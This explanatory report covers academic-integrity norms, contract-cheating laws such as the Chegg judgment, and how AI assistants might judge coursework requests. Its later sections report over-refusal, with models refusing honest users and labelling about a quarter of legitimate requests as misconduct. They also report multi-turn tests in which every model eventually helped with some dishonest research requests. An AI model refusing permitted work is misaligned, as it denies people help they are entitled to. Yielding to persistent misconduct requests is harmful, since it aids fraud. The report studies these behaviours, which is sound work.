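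This is a large difference, but four surveys can't represent most of the world, and they include France, which makes it hard to describe the divide as one between Western and other cultures. The surveys also measured experience of a practice rather than approval of it. Researchers who report "misuse" of authorship evidently see something wrong with it, so the higher figure may reflect junior staff who can't refuse their head of department more than a local belief that heads deserve the credit.

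Some researchers probably do hold that belief. They may think that a person who founded the laboratory, raised its funds and trained its staff has earned a place on every paper. This disagreement is about values, because it concerns what deserves credit, and it would remain even if nobody were deceived. But readers in other countries can't be expected to know a laboratory's custom. A statement of what each person did would correct their expectations without settling who deserves credit. An assistant helping a junior researcher draft a paper could offer to write one.

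## Where contract cheating is a crime, and whom the laws cover

Universities and journals enforce most integrity norms themselves, but several countries have laws against contract cheating. These laws agree on the central case, a business that sells essays to students. They differ on unpaid help and on what a supplier must know to break the law, and the main ones in English-speaking countries are older than ChatGPT. If the laws agreed fully and clearly covered AI companies, they would give an assistant a firm rule for at least one of the four practices.

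### Who commits the offence

American states began to ban the sale of term papers in the 1970s. New Zealand created a national offence in 2011, now in its *Education and Training Act 2020*. Ireland added an offence to its *Qualifications and Quality Assurance (Education and Training) Act 2012* in 2019. In Australia, government advisers recommended an offence modelled on New Zealand's, according to the parliament's *Bills Digest No. 84, 2019–20*. Parliament then passed the *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Amendment (Prohibiting Academic Cheating Services) Act* (2020). England followed with the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022*.

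| Place | Who commits the offence | Is payment necessary? | What the supplier must know or intend | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Zealand | Suppliers, advertisers and publishers of adverts | No | Must intend to give the student an unfair advantage | NZ$10,000 fine |
| Australia (criminal) | Suppliers, people who arrange the supply, advertisers | The supplier needs a commercial purpose | Need not know that the work is for assessment | Two years in prison, 500 penalty units, or both |
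| Australia (civil) | The same people | No | No requirement stated | 500 penalty units, or five times that for a company |
| Ireland | Suppliers, people who arrange the supply, advertisers and publishers of adverts | No | Intent matters for some acts only | €100,000 fine, five years in prison, or both |
| England | Suppliers, people who arrange the supply, advertisers | The supplier must act in the course of business | Can plead reasonable ignorance | Fine |
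| California, New York, Texas | Suppliers and advertisers | Yes, or an intent to profit (Texas) | Knew, or should have known, that a student would submit the work | Injunction in California; misdemeanour in New York and Texas |

QQI's *Prosecution of contract cheating* is the source for the Irish penalties. QQI, the state qualifications agency, brings the prosecutions. Its definition of contract cheating also includes commercial services that paraphrase text to evade plagiarism software.

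The four national laws target the people who supply the work and leave universities to deal with the students. Under England's Act, the most explicit of the four, a student doesn't commit the offence, or help to commit it, merely by using a contract cheating service.

China is harder on students. Since 2015 its Criminal Law has made it a crime to sit a state examination for someone else, or to let someone else sit it for you, whether or not anyone is paid. People who organise the cheating can go to prison for up to seven years in serious cases. These provisions cover examinations prescribed by law, such as the university entrance exam, but not coursework. A student who submits a ghostwritten thesis can lose the degree, and a student who writes one for somebody else can be expelled.

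Where supplying essays to students is a crime, whether someone has committed it usually depends on the rules of the course. In England, work counts as the student's own if they had only the help that the assignment permits. The main Irish offence covers work done without authorisation from whoever set it, and the Australian law covers tasks that students must do personally. A court, like an AI assistant, therefore has to find out what the lecturer allowed. If an instructor lets two students merge their solutions, none of these laws is a reason to stop them.

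The laws differ most on unpaid help. Suppose a woman writes her brother's university essay as a favour. She could be committing an offence in Ireland, and in New Zealand if she means to give him an unfair advantage. In Australia she could face a civil penalty but not a conviction. In England she would not be committing an offence, because she isn't running a business.

Ordinary editing is generally legal. The official explanation of the Australian bill, quoted in IPEd's *Deterring academic cheating services*, gives the example of a student who pays an editor to correct the grammar and formatting of a doctoral thesis. The editor breaks no law because the university allows editing and the corrections aren't a substantial part of the work. The English government's explanatory notes to *Part 4* of the 2022 Act likewise exclude tutoring and legitimate proofreading.

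### Countries without the offence, and a European minimum

Many countries have no law against selling an essay, and some of them put the legal risk on the student. Some German universities require students to declare formally, in place of an oath, that a thesis is their own work, and a false declaration is a crime. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia can also fine students up to €50,000 for deliberately cheating in university assessments. The law also varies within Britain, since the English offence covers courses at English institutions but not those at universities in Edinburgh.

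The European Union has not banned contract cheating. The European Students' Union explains in its *Resolution on combating contract cheating in the EHEA* that education is a national responsibility, so several member states have acted on their own.

The Council of Europe tried to set a common minimum in July 2022. Its recommendation, *Countering Education Fraud* (2022), defines education fraud as behaviour in education intended to deceive and obtain an unfair advantage. This includes plagiarism, doing work in an enrolled student's place, and the activities of essay mills, which contract with students to complete assignments for financial gain. It does not include private tutoring. Under the recommendation, governments should take steps to prohibit advertising for education fraud services and consider new laws where needed.

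The Council of Europe also wants governments to help each other prosecute any organisation that does part of its business in a member state, even if it supplies the essay wholly outside that state. This is sensible because the writer, the website and the student are often in three different countries. But the recommendation isn't binding and repeatedly defers to national legislation, so it is closer to a set of shared terms than to a shared law. The Council will review it after five years, in 2027, and asks governments to watch for new technology that might belong on the list.

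### The Chegg case

In March 2026 Australia's Federal Court ordered Chegg, an American homework company, to pay A$500,000 for breaking academic cheating laws. The regulator, TEQSA, calls the penalty an Australian first (*Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws*). The judgment, Lenehan (2026), *Chief Executive Officer of the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg*, is the most useful guide so far to what these laws mean for online services.

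Chegg's subscribers could post questions, and experts in India answered them. In 2021 and 2022 three students at Monash University submitted such answers with few or no changes. One had posted screenshots of an exam on the day it was held. Another's answer to an engineering assignment still contained the expert's errors. In the third case, a different subscriber seems to have posted the programming task, and the student found the answer on the site. That didn't help Chegg, because TEQSA doesn't have to prove that a service supplied work to a particular student.

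Chegg's subscribers promised not to submit the answers as their own, and Chegg reminded them of the honour code each time they posted a question. It also trained its experts to look for words such as "exam" and "quiz". Lenehan treated these measures as relevant to the size of the penalty, but they didn't prevent liability.

The penalty was less than a third of the maximum of A$1,665,000 for three contraventions. It was small relative to Chegg's worldwide revenue but substantial relative to its Australian revenue, about US$2.2 million in 2025. Chegg admitted the contraventions and agreed to the penalty, so the court heard no opposing argument. A company that contested the case might have obtained a narrower reading of the law.

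Australia has relied more on blocking websites than on suing their owners. The Act lets TEQSA ask the court to order internet providers to block a cheating site and search engines to stop listing it. CAQA (2025), an Australian education consultancy, reports that TEQSA had disrupted almost 290 sites by late 2023 and blocked a further 60 in 2025. TEQSA's *Sector alert* warns universities that cheating services also reach students through posters and business cards on campus and by infiltrating class messaging groups.

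New Zealand's best-known case, against an Auckland essay business called Assignment4U, relied on proceeds-of-crime law rather than the cheating offence.

### Could these laws reach an AI company?

No court has decided whether any of these laws covers an AI company, or an operator that builds an essay service on its model. The Chegg judgment doesn't discuss AI. The wording of the laws suggests some answers, but a court could reject them.

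A chatbot can't commit an offence, but a company is a legal person and could be the supplier. The English definition covers a service of completing all or part of an assignment for a student, and doesn't require a human to do the work. It also covers material that the supplier prepares in connection with the assignment and that the student could use. An essay that a model writes in response to a pasted assignment sheet seems to meet that description.

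Australia's definition is harder to apply because of the word "work". Lenehan took it to mean the intellectual labour of the person concerned, although its ordinary meanings also include the product of labour. Chegg's experts had clearly performed intellectual labour. When a model writes an essay, the people at the AI company did theirs months earlier, when they built the model, so the company could argue that nobody did the student's work.

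TEQSA could reasonably reply that it would be odd if the broader reading exempted a service that can do a whole assignment by itself, since Lenehan preferred that reading partly because a narrow one would frustrate the purpose of the law. An AI essay would easily count as "work" if the word meant the product. But Chegg was liable because its experts were either its agents or third persons whose services it arranged. A model is neither in law, so TEQSA would have to show that the AI company itself supplied the work.

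Charging for a subscription would probably make the service commercial. Australia's criminal offence requires a purpose related to financial gain, and a company that charges a monthly fee has one, even if most of its customers never cheat. A free plan might also qualify if it is meant to attract paying customers. In England, the company only has to be acting in the course of business. The Chegg judgment didn't settle the point because TEQSA used the civil provision, which doesn't require a commercial purpose.

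The supplier's knowledge is a bigger obstacle. In New Zealand a prosecutor has to show that the supplier intended to give the student an unfair advantage. A company has that intention if a director, employee or agent has it, but normally nobody at an AI company reads the request before the model answers it.

In England the company has a defence if it can prove that it did not know, and could not with reasonable diligence have known, any one of three things: that the student might use the text in the assignment, that they had to do the assignment personally, or that the help wasn't permitted. This defence would be plausible if a user had only asked for an essay on *Hamlet*, but less so if they had pasted in a sheet headed "individual assignment, 40% of final mark". In the second case, a court would have to decide whether a company knows what a user has told its model, or could have known it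 with reasonable diligence.

The company couldn't rely on its terms of use alone, either. Under England's Act, a standard written term, such as a promise not to use the material in an assignment, is not sufficient evidence by itself. OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty resembles Chegg's honour code in this respect. It might help to show good faith, but judging by the Chegg case, it wouldn't be a complete defence.

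None of the four national laws exempts a service simply because it is general-purpose. England exempts material that is already generally available, such as free study aids and textbooks. The exemption covers BBC Bitesize, a revision website, but not a chatbot that writes a new essay on request.

An operator that sells essays is easier to prosecute than the company whose model it uses. The operator deals with students directly, and its advertising shows what it expects them to do with the text. It could commit the advertising offence before anyone orders an essay. The AI company has no contact with the students and would be hard to prosecute unless it knew what the operator was selling. A university that runs its own assistant faces little risk of prosecution, since it can authorise the help that the assistant gives.

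Regulators have so far shown little interest in prosecuting AI companies. TEQSA's 2025 guidance on AI starts from the view that universities can't detect AI use with certainty and need to change how they assess students. Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* describes this as an apparent reversal of the regulator's approach to essay businesses, which it had hoped to defeat through legislation and the courts. The guidance suggests that TEQSA sees more promise in changing assessment than in prosecuting AI companies, though it doesn't give them immunity.

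### How many students buy their work

The usually cited figure for commercial contract cheating comes from Newton (2018), *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education and Is It Increasing?* Newton combined 71 samples, going back to 1978 and covering 54,514 students, and found that 3.5% admitted to paying someone to do their work. In the samples from 2014 onwards, 15.7% did.

The two figures are not comparable enough to conclude that contract cheating more than quadrupled. The recent samples were few and came from different places than the older ones. Researchers also asked different questions and mostly surveyed whichever students were easy to reach. Both figures could also be much too low, as the indirect estimates from Australia suggest.

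The definition also has a large effect on the total. For *Assignment outsourcing*, Awdry (2021) surveyed students in many countries about getting assignments from friends, relatives and other students as well as from businesses. Students more often got them from people they knew than from commercial sites. English law would not cover most of these cases, while Irish law could cover many of them. If researchers also counted AI, as UNE's definition does, the total would presumably be much higher again.

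The commercial trade may be shrinking. Chegg had about 117,000 subscribers in Australia in 2022, and Lenehan puts the current number at 33,140. Subscribers don't necessarily cheat, and people can leave for many reasons, but The Age's *Did AI Kill the Contract Cheater?* (2026) also describes a shift from traditional contract cheating to AI in Australian universities. If students are moving to AI, the laws now cover a smaller share of cheating than when legislators passed them.

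### From Nairobi to Melbourne

Kenya has many well-educated people who can't find work that matches their degrees, and writing essays for foreign students pays better than many of the alternatives. People in the business usually call it academic writing. Stockman and Mureithi (2019) interviewed several writers for the New York Times article *Cheating, Inc.* One of them, a university student in Nyeri who needed money for tuition and rent, said the work was cheating but felt she had little choice because she had to make a living.

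This writer shares the norm that her customers are breaking. Other writers take more pride in the work. *The Shadow Scholars* (2024), a documentary in which the sociologist Patricia Kingori meets Kenyan writers, presents them as able scholars whose work earns degrees for other people. A few interviews can't show which attitude is more common, but they give us reason not to assume that the trade depends on a Kenyan belief that selling essays is honest. By 2023, some writers were losing customers to ChatGPT, according to the news site Rest of World.

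Suppose the freelance writer in Nairobi asks an assistant for an essay that a client in Melbourne will submit. The writer probably breaks no Kenyan law, because Kenya has no equivalent offence for university coursework. But the writer is supplying work for money to a student on an Australian course, and TEQSA's *Legislation* says that the Australian offence applies whether the supplier is in Australia or elsewhere. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the writer knew the client was enrolled on such a course, although an honest and reasonable mistake could be a defence.

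In practice, the writer is unlikely to face an Australian court. Countries generally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and Kenya has no matching offence. If the writer works through an agency, TEQSA could more easily block the agency's website, or sue the agency if it had money in Australia. In the Chegg case, the company paid, and TEQSA took no action in those proceedings against the experts in India who had written the answers.

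The client in Melbourne commits no offence under the Australian Act by buying the essay. Lenehan notes that parliament chose not to punish students, who remain subject to their universities' discipline. That discipline can be serious, and Monash found that all three students in the Chegg case had plagiarised. The writer earns a modest fee but faces, at least on paper, two years in prison, even though the student gains more from the essay.

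The AI company has the strongest legal position of the three because it supplies text to the writer, who isn't a student, and the Australian law concerns services to students. TEQSA could argue that the company did the work for the client through the writer, or that it helped the writer to commit an offence. The second argument would normally require the company to know about the offence, which again raises the question of whether a company knows what its model has been told. California's law wouldn't cover this case even if the company were based there, because it concerns work submitted to colleges in California. If the client asked the assistant directly, the company could no longer argue that its user wasn't a student.

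Australia's law most clearly forbids the transaction, but neither the developer nor the user is in Australia, so OpenAI's rule on applicable law gives an uncertain answer. An assistant that looked up the law in the user's country would find nothing against the essay. It would need to check the law where the client is enrolled instead, which it can do only if the user mentions Melbourne.

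## Whether an assistant can tell which norm applies

An assistant knows that an essay will be submitted in Melbourne only if the user mentions it. The same is true of most facts that decide whether help is acceptable, such as the course, the instructor's rules and whether the work will be graded. Without these facts, the assistant has to rely on weaker evidence.

### What the assistant can observe

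| What the assistant may see | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The language of the message | Where the user grew up | Students in Nairobi, Melbourne and New York all write in English |
| The user's location, if the service passes it on | Which country's laws and customs apply | The user may study online or be home for the summer |
| The operator's instructions | A school's or university's own rules | A general chat service has no course rule to pass on |
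| The pasted assignment | The task, and sometimes its weight in the final mark | Many assignment sheets don't mention AI or group work, and users can leave parts out |
| The user's own account | The purpose, the audience and the instructor's wishes | The user may be mistaken or lying |

If a user pastes a sheet headed "individual assignment, 40% of final mark", the assistant can tell that the work is graded and meant to be done alone. It can infer little from the absence of such a heading, because honest students also paste only the question they need help with.

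The user's account is often the best evidence available, but the way a user tells a story can sway a model's judgment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of four models that varied the narration and the form of the question but kept the moral conflict the same. Superficial edits made comparatively little difference, but the verdicts were highly sensitive to changes in point of view. A student who describes merging two solutions might therefore get a more sympathetic answer than a classmate who complains about the same act. An assistant can reduce this risk by looking for checkable facts in the account, such as what the instructor said about group work, instead of judging who seems to be in the right.

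### AI rules within one city or university

Even an assistant that knows a student's exact location may not know which rule applies. On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted generative AI for the coming school year. New York banned student-facing tools up to eighth grade, affecting nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office (2026). Los Angeles barred all its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Until then, Los Angeles students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after some training, according to K-12 Dive.

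New York's high schools have different rules again. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists five approved pilot programmes, including a maths tool that students may use in class but never for homework. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that the pilots can include at most 50,000 students, about 17% of the city's high school students. Students with disabilities and students learning English keep the tools they need. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade. An assistant would therefore need to know the user's grade, school and role, and whether an exemption applies.

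These bans are only partly integrity norms, since they mainly control which software schools provide and leave open what help a pupil may honestly use at home. Chalkbeat found that New York's new guidance included little about students using AI outside school to cheat on writing assignments, and that many schools had written their own policies while they waited for it. In Los Angeles, a web filter blocks AI sites on district Chromebooks, according to LAist, but it can't stop a pupil from using a parent's laptop. So if a 13-year-old in Brooklyn asks for help with an essay at home, the assistant can't tell from the city's ban whether the teacher would object.

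Rules can vary just as much between courses at the same university. California State University San Marcos has no single policy on AI in coursework. The university's *Academic Integrity and AI* gives examples of rules students may find in a syllabus. One course allows AI at any stage if students disclose it, another allows it only for brainstorming and grammar, and a third bans it completely. A student taking all three could ask an assistant for a list of essay topics in each and break the rules only in the third.

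CSUSM tells students to assume that AI is not allowed unless the instructor has given permission. It also counts submitting a paragraph that AI has rephrased, without acknowledgement, as plagiarism. An assistant that knew its user was a CSUSM student could pass on both rules, but it still couldn't tell whether the student's instructor had given permission.

### What models know about cultural norms

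Researchers have tested whether models know and respect the customs of different countries. An assistant that tries to infer an integrity norm from a user's nationality would first need to understand the country, then decide how much weight to give it.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested what models do when a local custom conflicts with a person's preference. In one scenario, a guest in India has to choose between waiting for the host to begin and eating while the food is hot. The researchers drew the customs from two databases, covering 75 and 149 countries, and had a model write the conflicting preferences. They varied the people's countries, ages and genders, and asked six models to choose between the custom and the preference.

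The country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and favoured custom more in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Llama and GPT often allowed the personal preference, whereas Mistral almost always followed the custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. Two students could therefore get different advice on the same request because they use different companies' products.

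Borah and colleagues also collected 4,098 judgments from 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. They agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because people know the exceptions to their own customs. The models had trouble recognising which scenarios divided people, and the highest correlation between the models' uncertainty and the participants' was only 0.24. An assistant that is confident about "the Indian norm" on shared homework may, like an outsider, be overlooking disagreement among Indians.

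The language of a message can also change a model's moral judgment without bringing it closer to local opinion. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in six languages. For one set of dilemmas, native speakers of each language supplied the reference answers. The models matched these answers best in English, scoring 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.57 to 0.63 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Some of the gap could arise because native speakers of some languages disagreed more among themselves. But models that adopted the norms that go with a language would probably not do so badly in Hindi.

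The language a model reasons in may matter more than the language of the question. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) studied 13 models in English and Chinese and attributed roughly twice as much variation to the language of reasoning as to the language of the question. A student who writes in Chinese could therefore get a different judgment depending on whether the assistant reasons in Chinese or English, which is unrelated to what the student's instructor allows.

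### Training a model on a country's values

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models national values directly. They used models to turn answers from a large international values survey into realistic questions, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The dataset has about 500,000 examples based on 100 people in each of 20 countries. They trained separate versions of a model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, then compared each version's answers with published scores for its country on nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy.

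Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Just telling the model which country the user was from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. An assistant therefore probably learns little that is useful about Indian values from knowing only that its user is in India.

People in India and Japan also tended to choose the trained model's answers over the original model's as more typical of their country, with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.71. In Brazil the figure was 0.58, too close to chance to be conclusive. The researchers picked questions on which the models differed most, so users would probably notice less difference in ordinary conversations. The trained models also remained much more alike than the countries, with only about 18% of the variation found between countries.

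Learning norms from surveys has another problem. If a respondent strongly indicated that bribery is justifiable, Agarwal and colleagues' dataset contains replies that defend it, because the researchers deliberately left decisions about such views to others. A model trained the same way on surveys of students could learn to tolerate cheating in countries where students tolerate it, even if every instructor there forbids it.

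None of these tests was built to measure academic integrity. Their scenarios mostly concern etiquette, general values and moral dilemmas, though one of the databases that Borah and colleagues used includes education customs. A good test for coursework would send a model the same request with different course policies attached and check whether the help changed accordingly. It would also include requests with no policy, to see whether the model invents one.

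### Adapting a model step by step

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, developed a method that leaves the main model unchanged and gives it a second model as a guide to local norms. It works as follows:

1. Researchers collect short statements of customs. Zhang and colleagues trained on 610 of them, from 124 countries and regions.
2. A model turns each custom into scenarios in which someone has yet to act, follows the custom or violates it.
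3. The researchers train the second model to read a scenario and state the custom behind it. They want it to recognise the custom even when people in the scenario are breaking it.
4. When a user sends a request, the second model lists the norms that seem relevant.
5. The main model reads this list along with the request and writes the answer.

For instance, if someone asks for sunscreen advice for a trip, the second model might add that locals expect modest clothing, and the main model would then mention suitable clothes.

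Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark of culturally sensitive requests with reference norms. A small model mentioned at least one reference norm in 52.4% of its answers on its own and in 76.8% with the trained guide. Two human annotators checked 50 of the questions and found a similar improvement, from 51% to 73%.

An untrained guide already raised the figure to 72.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from having a second, larger model write down the norms first. The measure is also lenient, since one correct norm is enough even if the answer contains several wrong ones. On average, only about 53% of the norms in the final answers matched the references, though some of the others may have been valid customs that the references left out.

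For coursework, the second model could read the syllabus and university policy instead of guessing from the country. If a Carnegie Mellon student asked the assistant to merge two solutions, the second model could write "collaboration requires the instructor's permission" before the main model answered. Without those documents, it might state a plausible rule that doesn't exist, and the main model might follow it. Zhang and colleagues warn that wrong norms can influence the answer. They also warn that their system doesn't reliably measure its confidence or resolve conflicts between norms.

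### Can writing help be neutral?

An assistant might try to avoid choosing between norms by only helping people finish their own sentences. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how such help affects people's writing. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote without suggestions, while others received short ones from GPT-4o that they could accept or ignore.

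The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Indians who used AI moved closer to the way Americans wrote without it, and the reverse effect was about half as large. A simple classifier's accuracy at telling the two nationalities apart fell from 90.6% to 83.5%, and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails alone. The researchers checked the grammar and found that corrected mistakes alone could not explain the change.

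The content changed too. The AI's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while another who used AI wrote more generally about lights, sweets, gifts and "joyous celebrations".

These were short texts, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current assistant might do better on a long essay. The experiment measured style, not views about honesty. But it is a reason to doubt that an assistant is neutral just because the user started the sentence. Among Indians who received suggestions, about 53% of the final text came from the model, compared with 42% among Americans. A student could reach that level by accepting a few words at a time, without asking the assistant to write an essay. If a course allows AI only for grammar,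 an assistant that completes sentences would take the student well past that limit.

### When refusing is better than helping

The assistant will often be unsure of the rule, so it has to weigh the risk of helping someone break it against the risk of refusing someone who was allowed the help.

Let p be the probability that helping breaks the user's rule, H the harm of helping in that case, and C the cost of refusing an honest user. On average, helping costs pH and refusing costs (1 − p)C. Refusing is better when

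pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (H + C)

Suppose that helping someone break a rule is four times as bad as refusing an honest user, so H = 4 and C = 1. The assistant should then refuse only if the probability that its help would break a rule is above a threshold of 1/5, or 0.2. For a doctoral thesis, H might be 19, which lowers the threshold to 0.05. For a weekly problem set, H might be 1, which raises it to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that refusing prevents the harm.

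Estimating p from a user's country can lead to bad decisions even if the national average is right. For example, two countries might each have 100 users. In both countries, 5% of requests in lenient courses would break a rule, as would 60% in strict courses, but more of country A's courses are strict.

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users in lenient courses | 60 | 80 |
| Users in strict courses | 40 | 20 |
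| Average p | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Decision based on the average | Refuse everyone | Help everyone |
| Total cost of that decision | 73 | 64 |
| Total cost if the assistant knew the course | 28 | 24 |

In country A, the assistant refuses 57 honest students in lenient courses. In country B, it helps everyone in the strict courses, most of whom are breaking a rule. If two students take identical courses, the assistant helps one and refuses the other because of their nationality. If it knew which course each student was taking, the total harm from its mistakes would fall by more than half in both countries.

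Wu and Bodhwani give a similar warning about models that match a population's opinions. In their hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of a second group of the same size choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall average of 50% right.

### Asking a question or adding a note

Instead of refusing or helping silently, the assistant could ask what the instructor allows, or help and mention a rule that may apply.

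Suppose a question costs every user 0.1 in time and annoyance, and stops half of the help that would have broken a rule. A note costs 0.02 and stops a quarter, mainly because some users didn't know about the rule. Honest users still get their help in both cases. With H = 4 and C = 1 as before, the average costs per request are:

| | Formula | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
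| Help silently | 4p | **0.04** | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Help and add a note | 0.02 + 3p | 0.05 | **0.17** | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| Ask first | 0.1 + 2p | 0.12 | 0.20 | **0.50** | 1.10 |
| Refuse | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | **0.50** |

With these numbers, helping without comment is best when p is below 0.02, helping with a note between 0.02 and 0.08, asking a question between 0.08 and 0.3, and refusing above 0.3. At 0.2, helping and refusing are equally bad, and asking is clearly better than either. The request to merge two solutions probably falls in the range for asking if the assignment has no rule about it, because universities have opposite defaults and the student can easily find out what the instructor wants.

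Asking works less well if people lie. If a question stopped only a tenth of the forbidden help, it would be worse than a note at every value of p. The wording also matters, particularly because OpenAI doesn't want its models to question users' intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. "Does your instructor accept joint answers?" is about the task, and it gives a student who doesn't know the answer a reason to check.

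A model also has to abstain when it lacks the information to decide. In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) had three native speakers and three models label 300 online comments about migration from Nepal. The native speakers judged that 39% of the comments took no stance on migration. When the models had to label every comment, they assigned stances to these too, and their labels agreed with each other more than the native speakers' labels did. When the models were allowed to abstain, they did so on most of the comments without a stance, but also on 5% to 16% of those with one.

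An assistant that must either help or refuse may have the same difficulty with a bare request for 2,000 words on nursing ethics. The request contains no evidence about a course, so the assistant can only guess which rule applies, and it would still be guessing if it asked a second model.

### Who gets wrongly suspected

A policy that does little harm on average can still put most of its mistakes on one group. Suppose an assistant becomes suspicious when a user asks for prose much more fluent than their own messages, and that it helps 1,000 students writing in their first language and 1,000 writing in their second. In each group, 100 want help that their course forbids, and the assistant correctly suspects 90 of them. But it also suspects 45 honest first-language writers and 450 honest second-language writers, because wanting help with English is normal for the second group.

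Across both groups, 180 of the 675 suspected requests (about 27%) would break a rule. That is above the 20% threshold, so an assistant that could only help or refuse would refuse them all. It would then wrongly refuse ten times as many second-language writers as first-language writers, although the two groups cheat equally often. Among second-language writers alone, only about 17% of the suspected requests would break a rule, so by its own threshold, the assistant should have helped them.

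The assistant could use a separate estimate for each group, but it would have to guess which group each student belongs to, and a student could avoid suspicion by writing badly. It would be fairer to ignore fluency and ask what language help the course allows. Some of these students may have special permission. New York's school ban makes exceptions for English learners, so an assistant that was strictest with them would withhold help from the students those exceptions are meant to protect.

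National stereotypes cause similar errors. *Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a user's profile and the topic of the question to choose simulated cultural experts to answer. If no expert matches closely enough, the system uses the cultural group nearest to the user's profile. It is therefore likely to treat someone with an unusual background as a typical member of a group they may not belong to. The system's alignment score rose from 0.208 to 0.820, but this score measures whether the chosen experts come from regions the system itself considered relevant, not whether users agreed with the answers.

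With academic work, a stereotype could make an assistant too suspicious or not suspicious enough. An assistant that associates Nairobi with paid essay writing might refuse a nursing student at a Kenyan university who wants a sample essay for revision. Even if one in ten such requests came from paid writers, refusing them all would turn away nine other people for each writer. Another assistant might assume that an Indian student comes from a culture of sharing and merge two solutions without mentioning that the course may forbid it, and the student could then face a misconduct charge.

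Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users explain their circumstances and dispute a norm the system generated. For that to work, the assistant has to state its assumptions. If it writes "I'm assuming your instructor allows joint answers" above the merged solution, a student whose instructor doesn't allow them can correct the assumption before submitting the work.

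## What helping, refusing and redirecting achieve

An assistant that has worked out which norm applies still has to decide how to respond. Refusing, or giving hints instead of answers, helps only if the student then does something better. Researchers have tested how often assistants refuse dishonest requests and how AI help affects learning, but they know much less about what students do after a refusal.

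### How often assistants refuse

Most of the tests concern research misconduct. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint repository arXiv, tested 13 models on requests about papers for the repository. The requests ranged in severity from an amateur seeking somewhere to post a theory of gravity to someone wanting to submit bad papers under a competitor's name. According to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. In longer conversations, every model eventually helped with at least some requests, though help here includes answers that only gave the user useful information.

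Claude models resisted most, and Grok and early GPT models least. Alemi works for Claude's maker, whose coding assistant designed and ran most of the test, so it helps that other researchers also found a Claude model relatively resistant. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested 16 models from six companies on five versions of each of 270 research scenarios. Four versions ask for help with misconduct, each less openly than the last, and the fifth is a legitimate request. Newer models generally refused to help with misconduct more often than older ones.

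In a follow-up, *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) asked eight models whether fulfilling each request would be misconduct.

| How openly the request states the misconduct | Refused (16 models) | Recognised as misconduct (8 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very openly | 79% | 98% |
| Openly | 56% | 98% |
| Less openly | 45% | 83% |
| Barely | 28% | 91% |

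Overall, the eight models recognised 92% of the dishonest requests but refused only 58%, so failure to recognise misconduct can't be the main reason they help. The 92% overstates how well they distinguish dishonest requests from legitimate ones, though, because they also labelled about one in four legitimate requests as misconduct.

Meguimtsop and Acuna then changed the models' standing instructions, as an operator could. Adding ten principles of responsible research raised refusals of dishonest requests to 86%, and refusals of legitimate ones from 2% to 4%. Telling the models to assess each request before answering gave 87% and 6%. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests are dishonest, and that helping with one of these is four times as bad as refusing an honest user:

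| Policy | Dishonest requests helped | Honest requests refused | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra instructions | 42 | 18 | 186 |
| List the principles | 14 | 36 | 92 |
| Assess each request first | 13 | 54 | 106 |
| Refuse whatever the model calls misconduct | 8 | 225 | 257 |

On these assumptions, listing the principles halves the harm compared with giving no extra instructions, while refusing every request the model classifies as misconduct increases it. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were dishonest, even listing the principles would do more harm than good. A university could add its course rules to the model's instructions, though the gain might be smaller because course rules vary more than research ethics does.

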